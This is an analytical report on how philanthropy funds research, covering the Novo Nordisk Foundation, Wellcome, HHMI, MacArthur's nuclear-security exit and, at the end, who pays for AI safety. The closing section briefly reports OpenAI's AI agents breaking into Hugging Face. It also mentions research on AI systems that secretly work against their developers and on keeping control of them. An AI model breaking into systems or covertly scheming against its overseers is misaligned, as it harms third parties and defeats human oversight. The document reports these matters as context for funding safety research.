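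Allan Randrup Thomsen, a medical professor and staff representative, said that even his faculty's interests seemed to follow Novo's priorities to some extent. He compared the university to Finland, an independent country that always had to take Russia into account. Heine Andersen, an emeritus professor of sociology, was disturbed that politicians and university leaders mostly applauded the money. Jørgen Grønnegård Christensen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, was not worried about the chairman's appointment. He expected conflicts of interest to be rare and pointed out that a chairman could not act alone. The board had hurried its choice so that the government, which was about to take more control over such appointments, would have no say. Some saw an alliance with industry as a way to protect the university from ministers.

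The history of the university's centre for metabolic research, which cost DKK 885 million, is better evidence of influence than the appointment. The newspaper *Information* reported in 2010 that the idea had come from the foundation. The foundation's director, Birgitte Nauntofte, a former associate dean at the university, suggested to her former boss, the dean Ulla Wewer, that the faculty apply for a centre. The two then formed the committee that would approve the centre's strategy and budget. Leif Søndergaard, a former staff representative on the university's board, called this the privatisation of research.

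University leaders reply that there would be much less research without the foundation. Wewer wrote that the health faculty was "completely dependent" on outside money, which had paid for important discoveries and attracted well-known scientists. University Post's *Foundation cash is tying up the university's funding for free research* adds that without the Novo grants, the university could not function or would have to cut its research significantly. *Tal om forskning & innovation 2026* (2026), from the national association Universities Denmark (Danske Universiteter), also credits foundations with lifting Danish research. These statements are probably true, but they also support the critics, because a faculty that cannot manage without a donor will find it hard to refuse the donor's ideas.

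The dispute over overheads is about the same thing. The foundation pays for research but adds at most 5% of a grant for financial administration, and under their agreement the university pays the rent and running costs of the centres' buildings. British universities face a similar shortfall on charity grants. Maria Theresa Norn of the think tank DEA warned that big grants can tie up a university's basic funding in activities its managers would not have chosen. Thomas Vils Pedersen, a union representative, thought the university should have politely refused some of them. A colleague of his had compared the system to a pyramid scheme, which needs more and more money to keep going.

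The foundation's head of communications, Steffen Pierini Lüders, answered that it needed to know what its money paid for and so could not cover unspecified costs. Applicants were free to list specific costs, such as equipment and technical help, in their budgets. This answer is fair for laboratory equipment but weaker for rent. Other foundations have paid more. The Velux Foundation, for example, accepted overheads of 25%, including 5% that the university did not have to specify.

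Thomas Bjørnholm, the university's former head of research, wanted the state to provide 60% of the money as basic funding and outside funders 40%. He feared that Copenhagen would otherwise become a "researcher hotel" with room only for people who brought their own money. At the time, outside funders gave about DKK 2.9 billion a year, almost as much as the state's basic grant.

### How scientists adapt

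*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) examines how growth in private funding affects scientists' choice of subject. It combines data on nearly 20,000 grants from 15 Danish public and private funders with ten long interviews conducted at the University of Copenhagen's health faculty in autumn 2016. Five of the scientists interviewed worked in an ordinary teaching department, and five worked in two research centres funded mainly by ten-year grants from one private foundation with ties to a large Danish drug company. The article does not name the foundation, in order to protect the scientists.

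In the grant data, the best-funded fifth of grant holders received 75% of the money, and diabetes received far more than other diseases. But public and private funders largely favoured the same few areas, above all biology and medicine, which makes it harder to blame foundations alone for the imbalance between fields. Kladakis and colleagues suggest that public money may follow private money, because scientists with large private grants publish more and then win public competitions. Both kinds of funder may also have agreed on where Danish science was strong.

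In the interviews, the centre scientists described having money for almost any idea, while those in the department described decline. The department scientists took on more teaching, joined each other's projects and moved into subjects that were easier to fund. Four of the five said they could not do the research they wanted to do. They said work on high blood pressure, the kidneys and basic physiology was losing out to work on metabolism, and one said a whole specialty had disappeared from the faculty.

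The centre scientists could generally follow their interests, but some also chose safer, more commercial projects so they would have publications for the next application. This is surprising in scientists with ten-year support, which at HHMI is meant to encourage risk. A possible explanation is that their careers were insecure despite the centres' secure funding, since a postdoctoral researcher there still had to win grants to get a permanent job.

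Ten interviews at one university cannot show how common any of this is. The study deliberately compared two groups, one known to be struggling and the other known to be thriving, and it could not establish whether the centre scientists were better funded because they were better scientists. The interviews also took place before most of the foundation's growth.

In a more recent survey, 75% of the researchers who responded felt at least moderately limited by how funders design grants, and 78% said they would change their research interests if they had free funding (Andersen and Schneider, 2026, *Forskningslandskabet i Danmark*). The complaint applies to public funders too, since they offer much the same types of grant as philanthropic ones. Ten funders, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, paid for the analysis, according to the LEO Foundation (2026).

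In 2021 a member of the Danish parliament asked the research minister whether foundation money was distorting the choice of research subjects. The minister replied that foundations' grants had grown markedly over the previous ten years and that foundations had spent DKK 3.8 billion on public research in 2018 (Folketinget, 2021).

### Computing, global health and public policy

The foundation has moved well beyond medicine. In 2024 it launched Gefion, a supercomputer for AI, together with the state's export and investment fund. Universities and companies pay to use it, and in 2025 the foundation set aside DKK 50 million to cover university researchers' fees. A machine such as Gefion, like a large telescope, gives its owners influence over scientists they did not choose. The foundation and the state fund are also investing DKK 293 million each in QuNorth, a company that will buy and run a quantum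 computer. In November 2026 the foundation gave DKK 100 million to a Nordic project that will use AI to run the overloaded electricity grid more efficiently (Jeppesen, 2026, *Novo Nordisk Fonden investerer 100 mio. kr. i AI-projekt*).

The foundation is also becoming an important funder of global health, just as governments are cutting aid. In 2024 it, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome each pledged $100 million to a joint programme, and part of the money is going into a search for new antibiotics. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also trains health workers in India and East Africa to treat chronic diseases, and has promised the World Health Organization up to DKK 380 million over four years.

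Critics doubt that the foundation can keep this work separate from the company's business. Adam Moe Fejerskov of the Danish Institute for International Studies told Green that "it can be difficult to know where the foundation starts and ends". He believes such foundations mainly aim to expand the markets of the companies they own. T1International, which campaigns for people with type 1 diabetes, accuses Novo Nordisk of keeping insulin unaffordable and wants the World Health Organization to refuse the foundation's money. The foundation did not respond to Green's request for comment.

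Fejerskov's point is strongest for diabetes and obesity, because health workers who learn to diagnose patients may also create customers for Novo Nordisk. It doesn't apply to the antibiotics, the quantum computer, or the school meals that the foundation supports in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. A commercial motive doesn't make diabetes training useless to patients, but it does mean that somebody other than the foundation should decide whether a poor country's health service needs to deal with diabetes first.

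The most recent criticism in Denmark concerns democracy. The political scientist Anne Skorkjær Binderkrantz and three colleagues argue in *Gavernes magt*, published by Politiken in November 2026, that private foundations are gaining influence and give away much of their money through personal networks. Their main example is a 2024 agreement on converting farmland to forest and nature, for which the state had set aside DKK 30 billion. A director at the Novo Nordisk Foundation texted the top civil servant at the economics ministry to confirm that the foundation's leaders had approved money for it. The grant was DKK 10 billion, the largest by a foundation in Danish history, and the two sides settled it within a few weeks without public debate.

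The foundation's own figures give the argument some support. Only about a quarter of the money it committed in 2025 went through open competitions, in which 16% of applications succeeded. Much of the rest went to large projects it had planned with ministries, universities and other partners, including DKK 200 million for a national gateway to Danish health data and DKK 500 million for a national academy for doctoral students.

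## Which conditions kept philanthropy in the lead

Only Cancer Research UK clearly gives more to its field than any other public or charitable funder. The Danish state spends far more on research than the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and NIH gives more than twice as much to neglected disease research as the Gates Foundation. In most of the six cases, therefore, the philanthropic funder leads more through influence than through the size of its budget. The shares in the table are fractions of different totals, so they cannot be ranked.

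| Case | Source of income | Budget share | Agenda-setting power | What the state pays for | What could end the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | Endowment from the sale of a drug company | About 15% of public and charitable health research in Britain (2022) | Owns a major genome institute; set early rules on sharing data and papers | Medical Research Council grants and units, most clinical research | Governors moving money to other aims; many years of poor returns |
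| Cancer Research UK | Legacies, donations, shops | 48% of public and charitable awards for cancer research in Britain (2022) | Chooses projects that universities and hospitals then help to pay for | Part of university overheads; many costs of trials | Falling donations; loss of state support for overheads |
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Endowment from the sale of a defence company | Research spending equal to about 2% of NIH's budget (2025) | Chooses about 250 scientists, who choose their own subjects | Most other biomedical research and training | Loss of its tax status; NIH copying its method widely |
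| Gates Foundation | Gifts from its founders and Warren Buffett | Just under 19% of world spending on neglected disease research (2023) | Decides which vaccines and drugs go into trials | Basic research; clinics that trials rely on | Closure in 2045, or a change of priorities |
| Optical telescopes | Separate large gifts | No reliable figure; over 75% of American light-collecting area was under private control (2001) | Decides which large telescopes exist and who uses them | Some running costs, instruments and research grants | Telescopes too expensive for donors |
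| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Dividends and investments | 27% of public-sector health research in Denmark (2020) | Plans centres with universities; offers more competitive money than the public council | University salaries, buildings and running costs | A long fall in company profits |

### Six conditions, none of which holds everywhere

Funders are steadier when their income doesn't depend on yearly appeals. Wellcome raised its spending in a year when its portfolio lost money, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation did the same while its main company's shares collapsed. Cancer Research UK relies on donations, and in 2020 it cut grants it had already promised. It still kept its lead, because millions of families have a lasting reason to give and legacies keep arriving in bad years. A large, loyal public can provide income nearly as reliable as an endowment's.

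The idea that philanthropy lasts where neither the state nor the market meets a need fits the Gates Foundation best. Malaria patients are poor and few live in rich countries, so companies and most governments have held back. Dengue also fits, since companies overtook NIH there once some patients could pay. But Wellcome works in a field that the British state has funded since 1913, and American and Danish biomedicine are hardly neglected either. Wellcome and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) do partly fill gaps within well-funded fields, but nearly any grant can be described as filling a gap, so this weaker version of the condition explains little.

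In most of the cases, the state pays for things that make private money go further. British charities, for example, pay little more than half the cost of the university research they support. HHMI is an exception because it covers nearly the whole cost of its investigators' work. It still benefits from universities and from scientists trained by NIH, but it does not need state money to complete each project. Sharing costs also carries a risk, because the other funders can stop paying, as Paul Allen found with his radio telescopes.

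HHMI is the best example of a funding method that public agencies find hard to copy. NIH copied it on a small scale with the Pioneer Award, so the difficulty is probably political. An agency that serves tens of thousands of scientists and answers to Congress would struggle to defend funding a few hundred of them to research whatever they choose. Wellcome's ordinary grants, by contrast, look much like the Medical Research Council's, and Danish scientists complain that public and private funders offer the same types of grant. Speed may be harder to imitate than any type of grant. Wellcome doubled its commitment to the Sanger Centre within days of Craig Venter's announcement, which few ministries could have done.

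The legal right to exist permanently cannot explain why some foundations stayed in a field, because most endowed foundations have that right, including many that left. Permanence is also not required. The Gates Foundation plans to close, and the donors behind the Lick and Yerkes observatories needed no permanent foundation because a telescope keeps working after its donor dies. Legal rules do help explain how two of the funders became so rich. Danish law let the Novo Nordisk Foundation keep control of its company for a century, and American tax law let HHMI hold Hughes Aircraft until it chose, under pressure, to sell.

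A foundation can lead more easily in a small country. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants paid for more than a quarter of health research in Denmark, but they would be a small addition to health research in the United States. HHMI is the exception here too, because it works in the world's biggest biomedical research system. Optical astronomy used to be small enough for a single donor to buy the world's largest telescope, but the price of such a telescope has risen roughly tenfold since Keck.

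### Large shares and large influence

A philanthropic funder can hold a large share of a field's budget only if it spends a lot or others spend little. Others spend less when the field is small or the need is unmet. The funder can spend more when it has a large independent income or loyal public donors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is based in a small country and draws its income from a very profitable company, which is why its share grew while the public research budget stagnated.

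Complementary state spending and distinctive methods explain how a philanthropic funder can be influential with a small share of a field's funding. They change what each pound or dollar achieves, but not necessarily the total spent. HHMI's influence depends mainly on its method, while private telescopes depend on universities and governments to pay for much of their use. Cancer Research UK has a large share and also gains influence from state spending. Permanence can prolong a lead but cannot create one, so it belongs to neither group of conditions.

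The two kinds of lead also end differently. A donor's budget share shrinks visibly in the accounts for years before it disappears, but its influence can vanish while its spending stays the same, for instance if a government stops paying overheads or if every agency adopts the donor's rule. After NIH wrote rapid data release into its own policy, scientists had to share their sequences whether or not Wellcome insisted on it.

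### Cases chosen because they lasted

All six conditions come from cases chosen because philanthropy lasted, which is a poor way to find causes. The six cases can show how often successful funders met a condition, but not how often funders that met it succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 foundations have at some time led a field, that 900 of them had endowments, and that ten kept their lead, all of them endowed. Only about 1% of the endowed foundations would have succeeded. With so few successes overall, the absence of any among the 100 foundations without endowments could easily be luck.

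US figures suggest that philanthropy rarely stays in the lead, at least in that country. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) found that nonprofit organisations paid for between 5% and 6% of research at American doctoral universities from 2010 to 2014, while the federal government paid for 63%. In the social sciences and psychology, the nonprofit share was 9%. Such broad categories can hide narrow fields where donors lead, but the low shares make it unlikely that there are many.

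Comparisons within the six cases have less of this problem because they include fields where philanthropy did not keep the lead. Optical and radio astronomers worked in the same country with the same rich donors, but only the optical astronomers already had large private observatories to defend. Dengue and malaria research had many of the same funders until there were paying patients for dengue. These comparisons support two explanations, the reluctance of other funders and the power of institutions that donors built early. They give much less support to permanence or independent income, which barely differ between the fields compared.

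A fairer test would list every field that a foundation led in a given year, such as 1980, and record who led it forty years later. Part of that record exists for international security. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) repeats a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice-president of the MacArthur Foundation, of the foundations that made grants in the field: 75 in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Cold War ended during those years, which removed some of the urgency, and some donors thought that arms control had stalled. The Hewlett Foundation later ran a nuclear programme that it intended to be temporary from the start, and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

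### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear security

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a large endowed American foundation, funded work on reducing nuclear risks for more than three decades. Its grants went to think tanks, university centres and other groups that study arms control, advise officials and arrange unofficial talks between hostile governments. The field is more policy research than laboratory science, but it counts as mature because it had journals, long careers and several independent funders.

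MacArthur probably provided between a third and two-fifths of private funding for nuclear security. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used a database kept by the field's funders and put private giving at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32%. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* (Todd, 2024) estimated that MacArthur's exit cut the total from $50 million to $30 million, which implies a 40% share. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reported 228 MacArthur grants worth $100.8 million between October 2014 and June 2020, or about $17.5 million a year, which is 37% of Toma's total.

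Some groups depended on the foundation much more than others. Toma called it a "keystone" because it supported several organisations that had few other large funders. In *'A big blow'* (Tierney, 2021), the director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told supporters that it had lost a $335,000 annual grant from a budget of about $1.2 million. By Toma's figure, the US government was spending $63.4 billion a year on nuclear forces, but it had little reason to pay outsiders to criticise its policy.

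MacArthur left because it had set a goal it could not reach. In 2015 it turned its nuclear grants into a "big bet" on ending production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and eliminating the stocks. The plan required a more stable system of nuclear treaties by 2025 and a global agreement by 2030. Gienapp and colleagues, whom MacArthur had hired as evaluators, found some gains. For example, grantees had contributed to the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and to a decision to study safer fuel for American naval submarines. But the United States had meanwhile left several agreements, and the evaluators saw no clear path from these gains to the global agreement.

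In 2021, the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would leave the whole field, based on an evaluation of one ambitious plan. Its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* gives the lack of a path to the plan's goal as the reason. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asks why the board did not choose a more achievable goal. The association had an interest in the answer, but its question was fair, because the evaluators had suggested repairs to the strategy and listed openings for further work.

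MacArthur eased its exit with about $30 million in final grants over three years, including $12.8 million for ten organisations it considered essential to the field. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), also written by outside evaluators, draws on 62 interviews from December 2022 to July 2024. Nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money, but most still doubted they could carry on as before, and a couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

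This evaluation is the closest thing to an independent assessment of the exit, but MacArthur commissioned it, and about half of the interviews were with grantees, who would naturally want more money. The interviews also stopped as the last grants were ending, so they were better evidence of fears about the exit than of its results. Toma had predicted a severe and perhaps permanent loss of experts, but a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because the donor advisory group Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year.

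Later evidence suggests that no funder has fully replaced MacArthur. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported that the nuclear programme's grantees were in the most trouble of any in the four programmes MacArthur was closing, because their field had so few other funders. Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the field's largest private funder, said in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) that support had dwindled. It and four partners pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, about a third of MacArthur's former rate of giving. In the first round, 12 of nearly 500 applicants won grants. These totalled $5.4 million, about 8% of the value of the promising proposals, based on figures in Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Carnegie also gave $8.2 million of its own to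 twenty organisations in January 2026, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026). These funders are trying to recruit others, so they have reason to stress the shortage, and their figures do not provide a new total for the field.

MacArthur had an independent income, could operate indefinitely, and met a need that other funders neglected in nuclear security, a field small enough for $15 million a year to matter. These conditions did not keep it in the field after its board lost confidence in the strategy. Rockefeller's departure from American biology had done little harm because NIH was already funding the field with far more money, but nuclear security had no such funder to replace MacArthur.

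An obligation to stay in a field is one of the conditions that kept philanthropy in the lead. Cancer Research UK could not abandon cancer without losing its donors, and HHMI would lose its tax status if it stopped doing medical research. Henry Wellcome's will commits his fortune to medicine, though not to any one branch of it. MacArthur had no such obligation. The Gates Foundation is an exception because it has kept its lead even though it can leave any disease it likes.

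### Whether public money drives out charitable money

Rockefeller's retreat from biology suggests that government spending replaces private giving. Economists call this crowding out, and they call the opposite effect, in which government spending increases private giving, crowding in. Donors who care only about the total spent on a cause can give less when the state gives more. But most donors cannot judge a laboratory's quality, and an expert-reviewed public grant may persuade them that the laboratory deserves support. *Government and charity funding of cancer research* adds that public spending might also signal which causes are worthy, a more likely effect in Britain, where the state seldom funds charities directly.

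Measuring either effect is difficult because good universities attract both kinds of money, so a simple comparison would find crowding in even if neither funder reacted to the other. In *Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations*, Payne (2001) compared each American university with itself over time to remove lasting differences in quality. She also used only the part of federal research funding that she could predict from factors that should not affect donations directly. On average, an extra federal dollar increased private donations by 65 cents at research universities, but reduced them by 9 cents at universities whose highest degree was a master's and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges.

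Payne's figures cover donations for any purpose, including teaching and buildings. Lanahan and colleagues tracked only research funding, across 3,460 combinations of university and scientific field from 2010 to 2014. They studied changes within each combination, accounted for other sources of money, and used earlier funding levels to predict later ones. A 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a 0.411% rise in nonprofit funding. They do not claim that the federal increase caused the nonprofit one, and their model failed a standard check for such methods, though that check is unreliable when a model uses many predictors.

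Percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because nonprofits start from so little. With nonprofit funding at about 5.5% of the total and federal funding at 63%,

extra nonprofit money per federal dollar ≈ 0.411 × 5.5 / 63 ≈ 0.04.

An extra federal dollar is therefore associated with about four more cents from nonprofits. This conversion is rough because an average over thousands of departments may not apply to their combined budget, but it helps explain how donors can give more and still lose their lead. If the relationship held for large changes, doubling federal funding would raise nonprofit funding by 2^0.411 − 1, or 33%, and the ratio of nonprofit to federal money would fall by a third.

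*Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also finds that federal money attracts other funding. It estimates that each federal dollar adds 33 cents from other sources, which include state and local governments as well as donors. The increase was greatest at lower-ranked universities and those without doctoral programmes, which fits the idea that funders treat a grant as a sign of quality. Payne, by contrast, found crowding out at the institutions with the least research. The results may differ because the working paper measured research spending, while Payne measured gifts of every kind.

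*Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, by Gannaway, Heutel and Price, examines records of every private donation to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. Grants from the National Science Foundation increased the number of donations but reduced their average size. Other federal research money had no detectable effect. Public grants may therefore bring in new small donors while leading some existing donors to give less, though evidence from one university is limited.

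*Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good* (Kyle, Ridley and Zhang, 2018) examined how governments respond when other countries pay for research that benefits everyone. It used data on governments and foundations in 41 countries, covering research on infectious and parasitic diseases from 2007 to 2014. When the United States spent 10% more on a disease, another government spent 2% to 3% less. To isolate the effect of American spending, the study used changes in how well research universities were represented on the congressional committees that set budgets. Such changes can alter American spending without altering other countries' demand for treatments.

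The United States supplied about half of the money, so even if all other funders reacted in that way to an American cut, they would replace only 20% to 30% of it. That supports the Gates Foundation's view that private money cannot make up for lost American aid. Given the recent European cuts, the figure may now be lower.

Research on charity in general is also mixed. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined earlier estimates and found that an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents in experiments but was associated with a 6-cent increase in data from outside the laboratory. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out. For science, Payne's study is the most direct evidence on donors, and it suggests that government funding increases donations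 to the universities that do most of the research.

A lasting private lead also depends on how governments respond to donors. These estimates do not cover that response. The Keck gift may have discouraged Congress from paying for a national telescope, while Wellcome's larger commitment may have encouraged American agencies to speed up their genome work.

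## Who pays for AI safety, and whether its market failure resembles that of neglected diseases

AI companies, governments and philanthropic donors all pay for AI safety. The companies have the most money, and they have a reason to pay that drug companies lack for sleeping sickness, because the work concerns their own products. But donors probably provided between a third and a half of the money in 2025, under a narrow definition that excludes most ordinary work on making products reliable.

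### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Many grants run for several years, so recipients will spend much of this money later.

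Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions, and runs experiments to test it. It will get $108 million outright and the other $52 million only if it hires well and needs the computing power. Coefficient was Resolution's only funder at first and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

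Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient also reports recommending more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, which may include the $36 million. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.

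Coefficient has sped up its decisions by requiring fewer approvals. A typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the official who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute 12 days after first talking to Coefficient. Few public agencies could match that speed, but requiring fewer approvals also means fewer people can object to a bad grant.

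Smaller donors gave roughly $150 million in 2025, though some of that money passed from one funder to another and may be counted twice. These donors often support the same groups as Coefficient. For example, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received commitments of over $30 million that year from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

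The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and does its own research. The ministry responsible, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Spread over four years, the extra money would raise the yearly budget by half, to £90 million. Coefficient's grant to Resolution would still be larger than that yearly budget. Other governments also pay for AI safety, so the British figures are a minimum for public funding.

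Companies' own spending on safety is the least known. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.9 billion on staff, but its breakdown does not list safety separately. Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis that companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. Epoch has a $68 million grant from Coefficient, so philanthropy pays for some of the best evidence on what companies spend, much as the Gates Foundation pays for the survey of neglected disease research.

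Counting people is the usual substitute. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The total depends heavily on who counts as safety staff, and it excludes engineers who spend only part of their time on safety.

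If each of the 373 safety researchers costs $1 million a year, the four companies spend about $370 million a year on safety staff. If these researchers use as much computing power per dollar of pay as Anthropic's staff do on average, that computing power costs another $530 million, for a total of about $900 million. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Payer | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
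|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI companies | No published figure | Perhaps $0.4bn to $0.9bn | Full-time safety staff at an assumed $1m each, without and with computing |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m (about $89m) | £60m (about $81m), plus any of the extra £120m | Budget for the financial year |
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn | Commitments, including grants lasting several years |
| Other donors | About $150m | Uncertain, but rising | Grants, with some double counting |

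If the companies spent about as much in 2025 as in 2026, donors provided a third to a half of the 2025 total. Among the older cases, only Cancer Research UK clearly has a share that large. But donors' share would be far smaller if the total included spending on every engineer who works to reduce chatbots' false statements.

Publications offer a rough guide to how companies' priorities are changing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind from their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The Anthropic result is weak evidence because the count left out much of the safety research that the company publishes on a separate site. Companies also keep secret most of their research on making language models more powerful,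 so a count of publications can overstate safety's share of their work.

### Why companies might spend too little

An AI accident could hurt people who never bought or used the system. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $100 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. On average, the precaution prevents $1 billion of harm, ten times its cost. But the company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so the precaution is worth at most $50 million to them, and a company that considered only its own losses would not pay for it.

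Safety knowledge also becomes a public good once somebody publishes it. A method for detecting deception in one company's model may work on a rival's model, and the rival can use it for free. If a study costs $100 million and would save each of four companies $40 million, they would save $160 million in total, but no company would save enough to justify paying for the study alone. A company can keep its methods secret instead, but then they don't make its rivals' models any safer.

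Competition also discourages caution. A company that tests a new model for two extra months gives its customers two months to try a rival's. It might accept a delay that applied to every company but refuse to wait alone. Resolution argues that the companies are building dangerous systems very fast and have more resources than the people who study how to control those systems.

Even people close to the companies accept part of this case. Wojciech Zaremba, a founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience programme of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a large stake in the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he acknowledges that AI companies invest heavily in safety, but argues that society also needs independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to check that companies use them safely. He compares these to the testing laboratories and electrical codes that made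 electricity safe. Coefficient Giving goes further, saying that nobody has taken responsibility for some critical safety problems. It had a reason to stress the gaps, because it was recruiting founders for new organisations at the time.

### Why companies might pay anyway

Banks, hospitals and software companies will pay well for an AI system that does what they ask. An agent that deletes a customer's files or leaks its data is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Safety research has made money before. In 2017, partly as safety research, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems by having people choose which behaviour they preferred. This method later helped turn language models into useful chatbots.

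Harming outsiders can also damage a company's reputation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and its chief executive promised independent evaluators more access. This suggests that bad publicity puts some pressure on companies to act, but in this case it did so only after the harm had occurred.

The commercial argument applies much better to harm to customers than to harm to everyone else. A customer who wants help designing a virus will see a model's refusal as a defect. Even honest customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against misuse by other customers.

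### How far the comparison with neglected diseases goes

| | Neglected diseases | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Mostly poor patients, few of them in rich countries | AI users and nearly everyone else, including people in rich countries |
| Who can pay | Patients and their governments can pay very little | Customers, AI companies and rich governments |
| What companies gain | Little from sales, some goodwill | Better products and fewer scandals, but little from protecting outsiders |
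| Who can do the work | Companies, universities and nonprofits, once they have a compound | Many people for theory; for the most advanced models, only people the companies let in |

The biggest difference from neglected diseases is that most of the people who would pay for AI safety, unlike malaria patients, can afford it. The market still fails because nobody can sell one household protection against a disaster that threatens everybody, when the neighbours would be just as safe without paying. Governments normally solve this problem by paying for the protection through taxes.

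Rich governments therefore have a reason to take over the funding of AI safety, as NIH took over from Rockefeller in biology. Britain's extra money in 2026 may be an early sign of this. But a safer model protects people in every country that uses it, so each government is tempted to let others pay. Other governments did this with infectious disease research when the United States spent more.

AI safety's market failure resembles that of dengue more than that of malaria, because dengue has some paying patients and AI companies have had rich customers from the start. Even so, the comparison fits some kinds of safety work much better than others.

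Customers pay for **reliable AI products**, as they do for dengue vaccines, so work on reliability has little need for donors. A grant for it may only save an AI company money it would have spent anyway.

**Independent testing** also has people willing to pay, since customers and insurers would value an honest result. But a company that pays for its own test can choose the tester, who may want to be hired again. Donors can remove that conflict by paying the tester themselves. Their money then makes up for a lack of independence in an industry that could easily afford the tests.

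Theory without commercial use has a stronger claim on donors. Resolution hopes to find methods that give people more confidence in AI systems, or to show why such confidence is hard to reach. A proof that a popular training method could never be safe would be very valuable to the public, but it might cost the company that discovered it a lot of business. Governments can pay for theory as they pay for other mathematics, so it resembles the basic biology that Wellcome supports more than research on sleeping sickness. It is also expensive for an academic subject, because the same researchers could work for AI companies. Resolution pays well above university rates but still can't match the shares those companies offer.

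**Preparation for rare disasters** comes closest to neglected disease research. A vaccine against an engineered virus may have no buyers until the virus appears, when it would be too late to start developing one. Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in part of 2026. In October 2026 the British government announced £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less, just as a drug company gives up little when it hands an unprofitable compound to a nonprofit. But governments of rich countries have a reason to prepare for a pandemic that they lack for sleeping sickness, because a pandemic would kill people in their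 countries too.

### Who controls access at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

| Group | What it will examine | Terms |
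|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
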